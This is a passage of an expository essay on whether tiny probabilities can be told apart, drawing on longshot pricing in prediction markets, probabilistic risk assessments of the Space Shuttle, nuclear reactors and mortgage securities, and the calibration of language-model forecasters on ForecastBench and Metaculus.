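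On Polymarket, longshots did worse in events with many contracts, which explains nearly all of the difference between −6.3% and +4.1%. They also did worse in the events that attracted the most money, which explains the −19.3%.

The average return per event was positive mainly because longshots in events with two to five contracts, about 9% of the total, returned 47%. About 80% of events had only one contract, and longshots in those lost 2.3%.

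The loss per dollar is uncertain for a different reason. A 1-cent contract that pays out returns a hundred times its price, so a few such payouts can greatly change the total. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe left out purchases at 2 cents or less, the loss per dollar was 24%, with a much narrower interval of 13% to 35%. The evidence of overpricing is therefore weakest for the cheapest contracts, which matter most for telling a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

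All three averages are correct, but they describe different bettors. The first describes someone who spread their money in the same proportions as the whole crowd, the second someone who put the same sum into every contract, and the third someone who put the same sum into every event. A claim that a market overprices longshots means little unless we know which average it uses.

None of the three directly measures how accurate the prices were as probabilities. Suppose a 1-cent contract has a true chance of 0.5% and a 9-cent contract has a true chance of 10.5%. The two prices are too low by half a percentage point on average, but someone who spends the same amount on each should expect to lose 17%. Similarly, longshots on Polymarket paid out slightly more often than their prices implied when each contract was counted equally, but their buyers lost money.

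When every unit bought is counted equally, longshots cost an average of 1.17 cents and paid out about 0.94% of the time. The average price was about 1.2 times what the payout rate justified, a tiny error compared with the hundredfold difference between a one percent risk and a one in ten thousand risk. But an average can be nearly right even if many individual prices are badly wrong.

### Politics, weather and sport

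The returns on Polymarket longshots also varied by subject.

| | Per contract | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Crypto | −15% | −13% |
| Finance | −3% | −72% |
| Culture | −26% | −19% |
| Technology | −21% | −19% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |

The bias was clearest in politics and crypto, where longshots lost and favourites gained on both measures, by more than chance would easily explain. Sports showed no such pattern, but the per-dollar figure for sports is too imprecise to be of much use, with an interval from −75% to +111%.

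Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found that prices of political contracts on both exchanges were too close to 50%. Le assumed that the log-odds of an event equal a constant plus b times the log-odds of its price. If the constant is zero, prices are right when b is 1 and too close to 50% when b is greater than 1. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a month before closing, b was 1.83. Ignoring the constant, an event priced at 70 cents would then have about an 83% chance of happening.

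The same correction would turn a price of 1 cent into 0.02%. For weather contracts in their last hour, b was 0.69, which would turn 1 cent into 4%. Both figures are extrapolations, because Le left out prices below 5 cents, where the size of the smallest price step matters too much. Still, a correction that seems modest at 70 cents can change a 1-cent price by a factor of nearly fifty.

Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker bias in politics than in most other subjects. Their result may differ from Le's because they counted each price once, while Le gave more weight to heavily traded contracts. Large political trades on Kalshi were made at prices especially close to 50%. Polymarket's political longshots likewise lost far more per dollar than per contract.

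### Why longshots cost too much

Traders may misjudge small probabilities. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which the average trader's belief lies a fraction β of the way from the true probability to 50%, the kind of drift toward a default that Enke and Graeber described. Values of β between 0.06 and 0.12 fitted the Kalshi data well. Without this bias, the model predicted that people who post offers and wait for someone to accept them would profit most on the cheapest contracts, but they actually lost money on those.

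The model probably fails for probabilities near zero. With β at 0.09, the average trader would estimate a 1% risk at 5.4% and a 0.01% risk at 4.5%, so prices of 1 cent would be rare. Yet the average longshot on Polymarket cost 1.17 cents. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also point out that a general tendency to misjudge probabilities should affect sports bets too, but they found no such bias there.

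Another possibility is that people enjoy long odds and knowingly pay extra for them, or give small chances extra weight when they choose. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the tenth of accounts with the strongest past preference for longshots made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases. But these accounts lost 22% of what they spent, compared with 20% for everyone else, so a small group of enthusiasts does not explain the losses. Buyers in general may still have a milder taste for long odds, since even enthusiasts should lose about as much per dollar as other people if they pay the same prices for the same contracts.

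Disagreement among traders may matter too. The people who buy a longshot are usually those who think it most likely, and the price can stay near their estimate if others have little reason to bet against them. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe consider this explanation consistent with their results but did not test it. In the model for Kalshi, disagreement alone could not produce the observed losses, but that result depends on assuming that traders disagree as widely about a near-impossible event as about a coin toss, which seems unlikely.

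Market design explains part of the losses. On Polymarket, longshot buyers who accepted an existing offer lost 31% per contract, while those who posted their own offer and waited lost 3.5%. Fees and inexperience cannot fully explain the losses, because longshots also lost money in markets with no reported fee and among the most experienced fifth of accounts. Most likely, some traders overestimate small chances, others gain too little from correcting the prices, and impatience makes the losses larger.

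### Prices near one in ten thousand

Every price in the Kalshi study was a whole number of cents from 1 to 99, so contracts on a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk could both trade at 1 cent, and neither could trade for less. Suppose 1-cent contracts pay out 0.4% of the time, so buyers lose 60% of their money on average before fees. All the contracts might have a 0.4% chance of paying out, or 40% of them might have a 1% chance and the rest a 0.01% chance. Every contract would trade at 1 cent in either case.

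The minimum price also creates some of the bias by itself. Anyone who pays 1 cent for a 0.01% chance of winning $1 loses 99% of it on average, even if every trader knows the true probability. Price steps and fees don't explain the whole bias, though Bergring argues in a student thesis that they do. Polymarket longshots priced between 2 and 10 cents also lost money before fees.

Exchanges now allow finer prices in some markets. Polymarket's *Markets & Events* lists the smallest price step as usually 1 cent or 0.1 cent, so the lowest price normally corresponds to a probability of 1% or 0.1%. In November 2026, Kalshi listed a step of 0.01 cent, which corresponds to one in ten thousand, for prices below 1 cent in its combination markets, where people bet on several events at once.

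A finer price scale helps only if traders can profit by using it. Suppose an event with a 0.01% chance trades at 1 cent. A trader who buys "no" for 99 cents expects to gain 0.99 cents. During the study period, Kalshi charged traders who accepted an offer 7 cents × p × (1 − p) per contract, where p is the price in dollars, and rounded the total up to the next cent. The fee for one contract was therefore 1 cent, more than the expected gain. For a hundred contracts, the fee was 7 cents and the expected gain was 99 cents.

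The trader also has to wait for the money. If a savings account pays 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest, a gain of less than 1% is not worth a year's wait. A year before closing, even a contract on something impossible could trade at almost 4 cents, because betting against it would earn no more than the savings account. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier research that fits this explanation. On another exchange, InTrade, longshots were overpriced long before closing but not shortly before it.

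Other costs make small corrections even less attractive. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach found that the gap between buying and selling prices on Polymarket was much wider for unlikely outcomes. In *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) tested a strategy of betting against temperature outcomes priced at 10 cents or less, one to two days ahead. The bets would have won 97.8% of the time but lost 0.13% of the money before fees and 0.23% after them, because each rare loss cancelled out the gains from many wins.

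Traders can profit much more from correcting the price of an unlikely event when it is too low than when it is too high. If a contract paying $1 on an event with a 1% chance traded at 0.01 cent, buyers would expect to get back a hundred times what they paid. A very low price in a busy market is therefore some evidence that no well-informed trader thinks the risk is as high as 1%. A price of 1 cent is much weaker evidence that the risk is higher than 0.01%.

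Prediction markets cannot price the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on a "yes" contract. Sellers could never lose, whether the risk was 1% or 0.01%. Traders who understood this would sell whenever the price offered a better return than a savings account, so the price would depend on interest rates and the smallest price step the exchange allowed. A contract on a smaller catastrophe could still pay out, but its buyers would have to trust that the exchange would survive and that dollars would still have value.

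## Can small risks be calculated instead of guessed?

Forecasters and traders judge the chance of an unlikely event as a whole. Engineers often work out how an accident could happen instead, measure how often each part involved fails, and combine the figures. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), can estimate the risk of an accident nobody has ever seen, because parts such as pumps and valves fail often enough to measure.

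### A small fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with the accident and branches down to the failures that could cause it. If the accident needs several failures at once, engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. If any one of several failures would cause the accident on its own, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when all of them are small.

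Suppose a chemical plant has to cool a tank at all times. Cooling stops only if the power grid fails and two backup generators both fail to start. The grid has a 4% chance of failing in any year, and each generator has a 5% chance of not starting when needed. The yearly risk is 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. Nobody has to judge a probability below 4%, and the plant's engineers can check all three figures against records of power cuts and generator tests.

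Now suppose both generators are in the basement, and the nearby river has a 1% chance each year of a flood that cuts the power and fills the basement. The flood causes the accident by itself, so the yearly risk is about 1.01%. The three original figures were correct, but the calculated risk was too low by a factor of a hundred.

Even without the flood, smaller shared causes raise the risk. If one generator failure in ten comes from something that stops every machine, such as contaminated fuel, the yearly risk with two generators is about 1 in 3,600. Adding a third generator would lower the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000 if failures were independent. With the shared cause, it lowers the risk only to about 1 in 4,900.

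Some early assessments calculated the chance of an accident by multiplying the chances that individual parts would fail. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million, on the grounds that three major subsystems would each fail only once in a hundred years. He contrasts such calculations with what happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion.

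Modern assessments include the shared causes of failure that engineers have thought of. Their failure rates for single components are usually sound. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared the rates used in reactor assessments with operating experience and found them generally consistent. Mistakes are more likely in the list of ways that parts can fail together.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

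The managers had not calculated their figure. NASA documents said that for crewed flights the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and that such programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

Simple counts pointed to a much higher risk than the 1 in 100,000 given by NASA's managers. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. The range safety officer who collected these figures thought that special care might bring the failure rate of a solid rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Feynman made a similar estimate for the Shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. If one new kind of fault appeared in the next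 250,000 seconds, and each engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, the chance of such a fault would be 1 in 500 per engine per flight.

One accident was enough to show that the engineers' estimate was far more plausible than the managers'. A loss after 24 safe flights is almost 800 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, than if it is 1 in 100,000, as the managers did. NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

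Analysts revised the estimate throughout the programme. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett list these results in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

| Date of estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | 1 in 35 | Mainly failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | PRA of some systems |
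| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar, without combining the parts |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full PRA |
| In hindsight, for the first flight | 1 in 12 | Late PRA model applied to the original design |

collectSPACE, a website about space history, carries a report of another NASA analysis that gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights. If the risk stayed at 1 in 12, the chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss was only about 12%, so NASA had been lucky.

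The later calculations agree well with the record. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a risk of 1 in 85 in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, when two of 129 flights had ended in a loss. But this is a weak test of the method, because the engineers built the model after both accidents and knew what had caused them. Benjamin and his co-authors therefore removed that knowledge from the model. They estimate that a detailed PRA just before the *Challenger* flight would have understated the risk by a factor of about five, which is a large error but far smaller than the managers'.

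The missing risk came from dangers that engineers knew about but underrated. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Officials said this left a safety factor of three, because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. Engineers also knew that foam from the fuel tank could damage the spacecraft, which is how NASA lost *Columbia*. In both cases, earlier successes had made people overconfident.

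Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights. Overall, it fell by almost a factor of ten, in steps that mostly came after the two accidents had exposed their causes. But a change in how workers applied the foam increased the total risk by about 80%, according to Benjamin and his co-authors.

New rockets generally fail more often than their later records suggest. Across 15 launch systems first used between 1957 and 1995, 21 of the first 75 launches failed, or 28%, compared with about 7% of all launches. The Delta rocket was an exception because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, so they had already dealt with most of the unexpected problems.

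### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers state the risk of an accident that damages a reactor's core per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first modern full probabilistic risk assessment, estimated the risk of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, so at that rate less than one core melt would have been expected. There had been more, but people disagree about how many.

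| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant melting of fuel in a commercial reactor | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 | Raju |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 | Raju |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| US light-water reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 | NRC |

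Raju counts the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima separately, because each also adds to the total of reactor-years. Benjamin and his co-authors count them once, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Raju is right about the average rate, but the three meltdowns are not independent evidence, so the uncertainty around that rate should be as wide as if there had been fewer accidents.

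Benjamin and his co-authors calculate that accidents were four times as common as the Reactor Safety Study predicted. They suggest that the true risk at the time of the study was four to ten times its estimate, since two of the three accidents came in the first 4,000 or so reactor-years. To explain the gap, they say that operators at Three Mile Island in the United States lacked instruments that would have shown them what was wrong, and that operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. Only the Fukushima accident came from a kind of event that the analysts had considered.

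Figures for newer designs are much lower. Westinghouse calculated a core damage risk of about 1 in 2 million per reactor-year for its AP1000, and Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju shows that the accident record would be practically impossible if reactors in general had been that safe, even if safety standards had improved exponentially. The record is weaker evidence about new designs than about the reactors that produced it, because the new designs had little or no operating history by 2012, but it does give a reason to distrust the method behind the figures.

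NRC objects to any worldwide count because dividing accidents by reactor-years leaves out differences between designs and sites, as well as the many improvements operators have made after accidents since the 1960s. It prefers a separate PRA for each plant. Recent results for American plants ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. If that average had applied all along, the chance of at least one core damage accident in 3,840 reactor-years would have been 17%, so the single American accident does not refute it. But the American record is only weak support for the average, because NRC's statistical estimate from that record has a 90% range of roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250.

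When each plant has its own PRA, the result depends on who does the modelling. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared Japanese reactors with American ones of the same generation and broadly similar design. The calculated risks averaged about 1 in 400,000 per reactor-year in Japan and 1 in 42,000 in the United States. Safety equipment that Japan added after Fukushima might explain a factor of about two in this roughly tenfold difference. Narukawa and colleagues attribute the difference to a combination of equipment, failure data and modelling choices, and warn against reading the low figures as direct measures of safety. For many Japanese plants, the calculated risk is higher than the one operators reported in 2004, before the new equipment was added. The figures also cover only faults that start inside the plant, and operators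 assess tsunamis separately.

Even so, the reactor record distinguishes a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk fairly well. Over 15,000 reactor-years, a 1% risk per reactor-year would have led to about 150 accidents, and a 0.01% risk to one or two. The actual number was between three and eight. Calculations for older reactors underestimated the risk but correctly put it far below 1%. It is much harder to check whether a modern plant's risk is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 400,000.

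### Mortgage securities

Before 2008, credit rating agencies calculated risks for investments built from thousands of home loans. A bank pooled the loans and divided the income into layers called tranches. When borrowers stopped paying, the lowest tranche lost money first, and the top tranche lost money only after the tranches below it had lost everything. The agencies gave the top tranche their best rating, AAA, and gave tranches near the bottom lower ratings such as BBB.

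MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, compares the default rates that the rating agency Standard & Poor's assumed in its CDO Evaluator software with what happened to securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to riskier borrowers. The assumptions date from June 2006 and cover three years. The results, as of July 2009, are for securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

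| Rating | Assumed default rate | Actual default rate | Actual ÷ assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12 |
| AA+ | 0.014% | 1.68% | 120 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 190 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 330 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 110 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

The software assigned AA+ securities a risk close to one in ten thousand and BBB− securities a risk close to 1%. The BBB− securities did turn out to be much riskier, and the assumed ratio of 63 to 1 was roughly right, since the actual ratio was 40 to 1. But both estimates were too low by a factor of about a hundred. An investor who used the ratings only to rank these securities would have done well, but relying on the percentages could have been ruinous.

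The AAA mortgage securities themselves held up better than their reputation suggests. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that they had lost an average of 2.3% by 2013. The average loss on the subprime ones was only 0.42%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the blog post *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). These losses are shares of the money invested, so they are not directly comparable with the default rates in the table.

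The worst AAA failures were in a kind of collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Banks bought BBB tranches from many different pools, combined them and divided the result into new tranches, and the agencies rated large parts of it AAA. Such a CDO might hold a hundred BBB tranches, each with a 5% chance of default, and have a top tranche that loses money only if more than 30 of them default. The chance of that is less than one in a trillion if the defaults are independent, but 5% if all hundred default together or not at all.

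The agencies assumed some connection between the tranches, but too little. They used a correlation of about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the tranches move together. Around 2006, a few specialists at one agency worked from the underlying mortgages instead and got about 0.8. They never wrote it up, because their method was simple and another team rated these products. When house prices fell across the country, BBB tranches failed together. According to MacKenzie, more than 80% of the CDOs of this type issued in 2007 reached an "event of default", which typically means that the assets were worth less than the AAA tranches alone.

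The ratings may also have made the loans riskier. Specialist investors used to study the BBB tranches closely before buying them. By 2005 and 2006, CDO managers were buying about 90% of those tranches, and they often had to buy something to earn their fees. MacKenzie suggests this removed a check on careless lending, but he calls it a plausible hypothesis and lists other causes of the defaults, including rising unemployment. A model based on older loans would have missed any such change in the borrowers.

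### Asteroids and tornadoes

Astronomers faced none of these difficulties with the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 rose from 0.05% to 3.1% and then fell to 0.004%. A correctly calculated risk often rises and then falls like this. Suppose that at first the asteroid could be anywhere on a line as long as 2,000 Earths, with every position equally likely. One position in 2,000 is a hit, so the risk is 0.05%. New observations shorten the line to 32 Earths. If the Earth is still on it, the risk is now 3.1%. When the line shrinks again, the Earth will most likely lie outside it, and the risk will drop almost to zero. This should happen in about 31 out of 32 cases where the risk reaches 3.1%.

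There have been too few asteroid scares to test the calculated odds by counting impacts. But astronomers can test the calculation by checking where asteroids appear in the sky, because they use the same laws to predict positions and collisions. They do this constantly with asteroids that will never come near us. An asteroid also has no parts that interact in hidden ways, and its orbit doesn't change when people publish a reassuring risk estimate.

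Tornado forecasters know much less about the physics of tornadoes, but they have far more outcomes to check their forecasts against. The Storm Prediction Center, a US government agency, publishes daily maps of the chance that a tornado will occur within 25 miles of any given point. The lowest marked level is 2%, followed by 5% and 10%. The United States has roughly 1,200 tornadoes a year, so the average place has no more than about a 0.2% chance a day of a tornado within that distance. The lowest marked level is therefore at least ten times the average.

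These forecasts cover the whole country every day, and the results are known within hours. A tornado should follow about 100 of every 5,000 forecasts of 2%, but if the true chance were 0.02%, it would follow only about one. Neighbouring places share the same storms, so 5,000 forecasts count as fewer than 5,000 independent trials, but a few seasons still include enough separate storms to reveal an error that large. Comparisons with later reports show that tornadoes occur more often where the maps give a higher chance. This is good evidence that people can tell 2% from a much smaller risk when they get frequent feedback. It isn't direct evidence that they can tell 1% from 0.01%, because the maps leave both blank.

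The Shuttle's managers had data from 24 flights, and the rating agencies had limited data from a period when lending was different. Neither had a theory as dependable as the law of gravity to make up for the missing data. Reactor engineers were in between, with good data on components but an incomplete list of the ways they could fail together.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. To get the overall risk, we also need the chance that the analysis is flawed and the risk of disaster in that case:

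overall risk = (chance it is sound × stated risk) + (chance it is flawed × risk if flawed).

Suppose the risk stated in a report is 1 in 10,000, but you think there is a 2% chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0011, or about 1 in 900. About nine tenths of this comes from the chance of a flaw. Lowering the stated risk to 1 in a billion would only reduce the total to 1 in 1,000.

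The same doubts barely change a larger estimate, raising a stated risk of 1% to only 1.08%. So if we doubt two reports equally and their stated risks differ by a factor of 100, the risks we should believe differ by a factor of only about 10.

Ord and his co-authors divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know that radioactivity heats it. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

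Such errors are common enough to matter. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. These rates are imperfect guides to the quality of a safety report, but given them, 2% seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that a report has a serious flaw.

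The argument arose from a debate about particle colliders. A 1999 study put the risk that one American collider would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the wider safety case. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. After correcting the flaw, they put the risk even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year. The risk can be low even when the analysis is flawed, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk in that case.

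Physicists sometimes state much smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned a probability below 10^−40. A risk that small adds almost nothing to the total risk, which depends almost entirely on how likely the analysis is to be wrong.

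The 2% and the 5% are still guesses, and people judge small probabilities badly. For a stated risk of 1 in 10,000, changing each guess by a factor of ten gives these totals.

| | Risk if flawed: 0.5% | Risk if flawed: 5% | Risk if flawed: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw: 0.2% | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 900 |
| Chance of a flaw: 2% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of a flaw: 20% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

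People can choose the top left corner to get a low answer or the bottom right to get an alarming one. Ord and his co-authors agree that nobody is likely to have accurate values for these inputs, and that for the collider we have very little idea of the risk if the safety report is wrong. But they argue that crude values are enough to show that we can't take the stated risk at face value. Anyone defending the stated risk has to argue that the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the risk if there is one, is well below 1 in 10,000. People who publish small risk estimates rarely do this. *Probing the Improbable* also considers that its own argument could be wrong. In the example above, someone who is 90% sure that we should accept the report's figure would still end up with a risk of about 1 in 5,000.

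*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the *Challenger* decision with decisions about AI, adds that rough expert judgements are unavoidable when people must make a decision and doing nothing is one of the options. That is true, but it doesn't make the judgements better. The formula is more useful for showing that a tiny figure is unsupported than for replacing it.

Past errors offer a rough check on the guesses. The Shuttle calculation would have been too low by a factor of about 5, and the Reactor Safety Study by a factor of 4 to 10. For three families of rockets, Benjamin and his co-authors estimate that the initial risk was between 1 and 10 times the risk from known dangers. Multiplying 1 in 10,000 by 4 to 10 gives 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 1,000, close to the 1 in 900 in the example. But experienced engineers built all these systems, and the mortgage ratings were wrong by much more. Risk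 estimates for a new technology might have larger errors than any of these.

A second analysis can reduce the problem. If two calculations both give 1 in 10,000, and each has an independent 2% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.04%. If the risk is 5% when both are flawed, the total risk is about 1 in 8,300. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach to address the fear that the collider would create dangerous black holes. It argued that they would evaporate, that any that did not would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and his co-authors also recommend having one team estimate the risk and another look for ways the disaster could happen. But two analyses can share a mistake, such as a wrong flood map. If they share all their flaws,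 the total risk goes back to about 1 in 900.

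## Are language models better at it?

A second analysis of a risk helps most when it doesn't share the flaws of the first. Language models are now the easiest source of extra forecasts, because they can answer thousands of questions. On ordinary questions about world events, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people.

### The contest with superforecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi AI's system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and ranked above them on the market questions. If the two were equally accurate,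 chance would produce an overall gap at least as large as the measured one about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

The human forecasts date from July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally forecast. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

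A second objection is that the market questions come with a recent market price, which forecasters can copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day they were due. That price was slightly more accurate than the one forecasters had seen, which was ten days older. Of the 527 sets, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it would have earned 70.9.

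But copying can't explain everything. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news before it forecasts. On 76 market questions, it had a Brier score of 0.085 without seeing the prices, compared with 0.096 for the prices. The events had already happened, so some search results could have revealed the answers, but the researchers estimated that fewer than 2% did.

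Metaculus avoids that problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet, and it collects new human forecasts each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

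We can learn little from these results about whether an AI system can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Calling every 0.01% risk 1% worsens a forecaster's Brier score by about 0.0001 per question. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions was 0.0047, 47 times as large, and even that could be luck. The superforecasters' market score rests on only 57 questions with known answers. If all 57 had been about events with a 1% chance, there would still have been a 56% chance that none of them happened. If all 297 scored questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament had been about such events, we would expect about three of the events to happen.

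AI systems have answered many more questions than people have. Some have made forecasts on about 3,000 market questions whose answers are now known. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Someone could check the recorded answers for errors, collect every forecast below 0.1% and count how often the event happened. With a thousand such forecasts on separate events, about ten of the events would happen if the true risk were 1%, and probably none if it were 0.01%. This count would be much more informative about small risks than a place on the leaderboard.

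### Hedging and Platt scaling

Language models tend to give forecasts that are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues call this hedging and suspect that it comes from training on human feedback. In one of their examples, a model estimated the chance that César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. From the record's age, it calculated that he had about a 0.13% chance of losing it each week, or about 0.6% over a month. The Paris Olympics were about to start, so a higher estimate of that risk was reasonable. But the model then lowered its forecast that he would keep the record from 98% to 97% as a hedge against unknowns.

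Forecasters can correct for hedging with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of a forecast by a constant a. A forecast of p becomes

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

This moves forecasts away from 50% if a is greater than 1 and toward 50% if a is less than 1. Le's correction for market prices also added a constant to the log-odds. Alur and colleagues set a to √3, or about 1.73, a value that other researchers had proposed. The best value for their own questions was 2.27, but they wanted to avoid fitting the correction too closely to those questions.

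| Original forecast | Corrected with a = 1.73 | Corrected with a = 2.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 13% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 0.035% | 0.003% |

The choice between the two values hardly matters for a forecast of 30%, but it changes a forecast of 1% by a factor of 12. Brier scores are almost no use in choosing between them. Platt scaling improved the average Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108, and the largest gains came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Raising a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves its Brier score by only 0.000024. The correction for small risks is therefore extrapolated from forecasts near the middle of the scale.

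Platt scaling may also be the wrong kind of correction. It assumes that hedging shrinks log-odds by a constant factor, but the model in the swimming example shifted its estimate by one percentage point. If a model adds one percentage point to every small risk, it puts a 1% risk at 2% and a 0.01% risk at 1.01%. With a = 1.73, Platt scaling turns these estimates into 0.12% and 0.036%. The first is about eight times too low and the second almost four times too high, so the corrected estimates differ by a factor of about three when the true risks differ by a factor of 100.

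### Why successful bots cap their forecasts

After its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. About 38% of the winners capped their bots' forecasts, setting a lowest and a highest probability the bot could give. Among the winners, capping correlated more strongly with high scores (0.48) than any other design choice in the survey. This is suggestive evidence at best, because it comes from about thirty people and the survey covered many choices.

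Capping could help because bots sometimes misread a question or rely on old news, which can ruin their log score. Suppose a bot calculates a chance of 0.01%, but its developer has set a minimum of 1%. The minimum lowers the bot's score by about 0.01 nats each time the event does not happen, and raises it by 4.6 nats when the event does happen. It therefore improves the average score if events that the bot puts at 0.01% happen more than about once in 460 times. A bot that misreads one question in a hundred, and gets half of those forecasts wrong, will be badly wrong once in 200 times, which is often enough for the minimum to help. Ord and his co-authors distrust tiny risk estimates in safety reports for the same reason.

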